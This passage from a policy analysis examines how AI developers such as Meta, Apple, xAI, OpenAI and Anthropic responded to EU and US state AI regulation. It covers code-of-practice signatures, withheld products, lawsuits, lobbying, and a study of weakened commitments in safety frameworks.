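Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

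The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) named 27 signatories as of December 2025, while the Commission's later list has 21. The later list omits eight lesser-known signatories but no major developers, and it adds two names, including the image-model developer Black Forest Labs.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, though it was still subject to the AI Act. According to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

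Signing reduced these companies' uncertainty about what one rule required; it didn't resolve a conflict between two incompatible rules, because they didn't face one. Kaplan's second objection was to the code's content, so Meta might have refused to sign even if the code's meaning had been clear.

The signatures also fit poorly with the simple model of waiting. The Commission couldn't fine these developers until August 2026, so they could have waited a year at little legal risk. Most large ones signed anyway, perhaps because they already followed much of the code, or because they wanted a good relationship with a new regulator.

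### Products withheld from Europe

In July 2024 Meta decided to withhold its next multimodal model, which could handle both images and text, from customers in the EU. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quoted the company blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The Decoder's *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now* reported that a text-only version of Meta's largest model would still be available there that month.

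Meta paused its AI training on European users' posts weeks before it joined other companies in an open letter. In the letter, quoted in GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, the companies called regulatory decisions in Europe "fragmented and unpredictable" and blamed privacy regulators for uncertainty about training data. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that EU privacy law has no clear position on collecting data from the web, so authorities in countries such as the Netherlands and France had reached slightly different conclusions.

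This is probably the best example of an unsettled disagreement among regulators affecting a launch. But Meta had a reason to exaggerate, since withholding a product pressures regulators to give way.

Later events don't fully support Meta's explanation. The European Data Protection Board issued its opinion on AI models in December 2024, and in March 2025 Meta launched a reduced version of its AI assistant in Europe. McKay reported in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* that it offered text chat in six languages and that Meta hadn't trained it on EU users' data. Meta didn't start training on that data until two months after the launch, so the assistant didn't depend on settling the dispute. Meta's license for its multimodal Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, still excluded developers based in the EU. Either the Board's opinion hadn't removed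 enough uncertainty or Meta had other objections to the rules.

Apple's delay is even harder to interpret. In June 2024, Apple said it would not release Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, or two screen-sharing features in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products, and argued that this requirement could weaken users' privacy and security. Apple brought the AI features to European iPhones at the end of March 2025. The same update added French, German, Italian and Spanish worldwide, so Apple might not have been ready for much of the European market any earlier. iPhone Mirroring, one of the screen-sharing features, was still unavailable in the EU then, which suggests that the law mattered more for that feature.

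Such delays have become rarer for AI models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organization GovAI, found no case between January and May 2026 in which a developer delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either place. GovAI suggests two explanations: regulators had clarified how privacy law applies to language models, and developers had become more commercial and had better compliance teams. Only the first would mean that settling a legal question brought products to Europe sooner.

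During those months, developers limited some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, to selected organizations. GovAI also reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos. GovAI thinks American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

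### Lawsuits and lobbying for one rule

xAI appears to be the only frontier developer that has sued a state in its own name over an AI law. Its cases concern Colorado's rules on automated decisions, California's on training data and Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. It mainly objected to what these laws required, not to a clash with another law, so it would probably have sued even if Congress had promised never to preempt them.

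No developer appears to have sued over the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. The most likely reason is that these laws require roughly what the large developers already do. A developer would gain little by winning, and it would have to explain publicly why it opposed a duty to publish a safety framework.

Lobbying is more common. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before it became law. The company preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state rules, but argued that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". When it released its compliance framework that December, it again asked Congress for a national transparency law that would apply only to the largest developers.

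In June 2026, OpenAI asked for a federal framework that builds on the three frontier laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan as writing those laws into federal law and then preempting the states. Google DeepMind has been more critical of state regulation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because it thought the rules would burden developers. In 2025 it called for federal leadership on development standards and warned that state rules could hinder innovation.

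Developers may want a single national rule because it would be uniform or because it would be weaker than state rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that frontier AI rules mostly rely on the same methods but differ in what they govern and how quickly companies must report incidents. A developer that wanted only uniformity could accept the strictest version of each state duty as the national standard. OpenAI's plan is closer to that position than Google DeepMind's objections are, but how close depends on the details.

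Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that companies with fragmented oversight spend less on lobbying, probably because they don't know which agency to focus on. AI developers seeking preemption don't have that problem, because Congress is the obvious body to lobby.

### Has safety work slowed?

There is little sign that developers have stopped safety work to wait for a decision on state laws. But companies publish few figures on safety staffing or spending, so a slowdown could be hard to see. The best available evidence comes from the promises in their safety frameworks.

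*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions of these frameworks, from seven developers. In 75 percent of the cases where a commitment changed materially, the new version weakened it, removed it, or moved it to a less binding or separate document. For example, a Google DeepMind threshold had referred to AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates".

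The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If we count those, weakenings were a little under half of all changes. Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57 commitments, although Meta had refused to sign the EU code.

Zhu also compared revisions before and after SB 53 took effect. The share of weakenings was 78 percent in the three earlier pairs and 72 percent in the five later ones. The difference and the sample are too small to show that the law changed anything. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person independently checked it. The study gives every commitment equal weight, so deleting a minor procedure counts as much as abandoning an important test.

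A developer can promise less without doing less safety work. SB 53 gives developers a reason to do so, because it lets California fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. That would be an effect of the law itself, not of doubt about whether it will survive. The fines can't be the whole explanation, because developers were weakening their commitments before the law applied. Competition may be another reason.

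A detailed promise doesn't guarantee good safety work either. McGowan told S&P Global that KPMG's tests of AI systems had found safeguards that were "not functioning as intended". Outsiders would also struggle to notice many changes to the frameworks. By Zhu's stricter measure, developers did not explain 64 percent of the material changes clearly enough for a reader to learn what had changed and in which direction.

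Uncertainty is most likely to slow expensive safety work that a developer wouldn't do unless the law required it. Of the duties in the three frontier laws, Illinois's yearly outside audit seems the most likely to be put off. The requirement doesn't start until January 2028 and Congress could still override it, so a developer has a reason to wait until late 2027 to hire an auditor. Anthropic has less reason to wait because its framework already includes commitments to outside audits, according to the Future of Life Institute.
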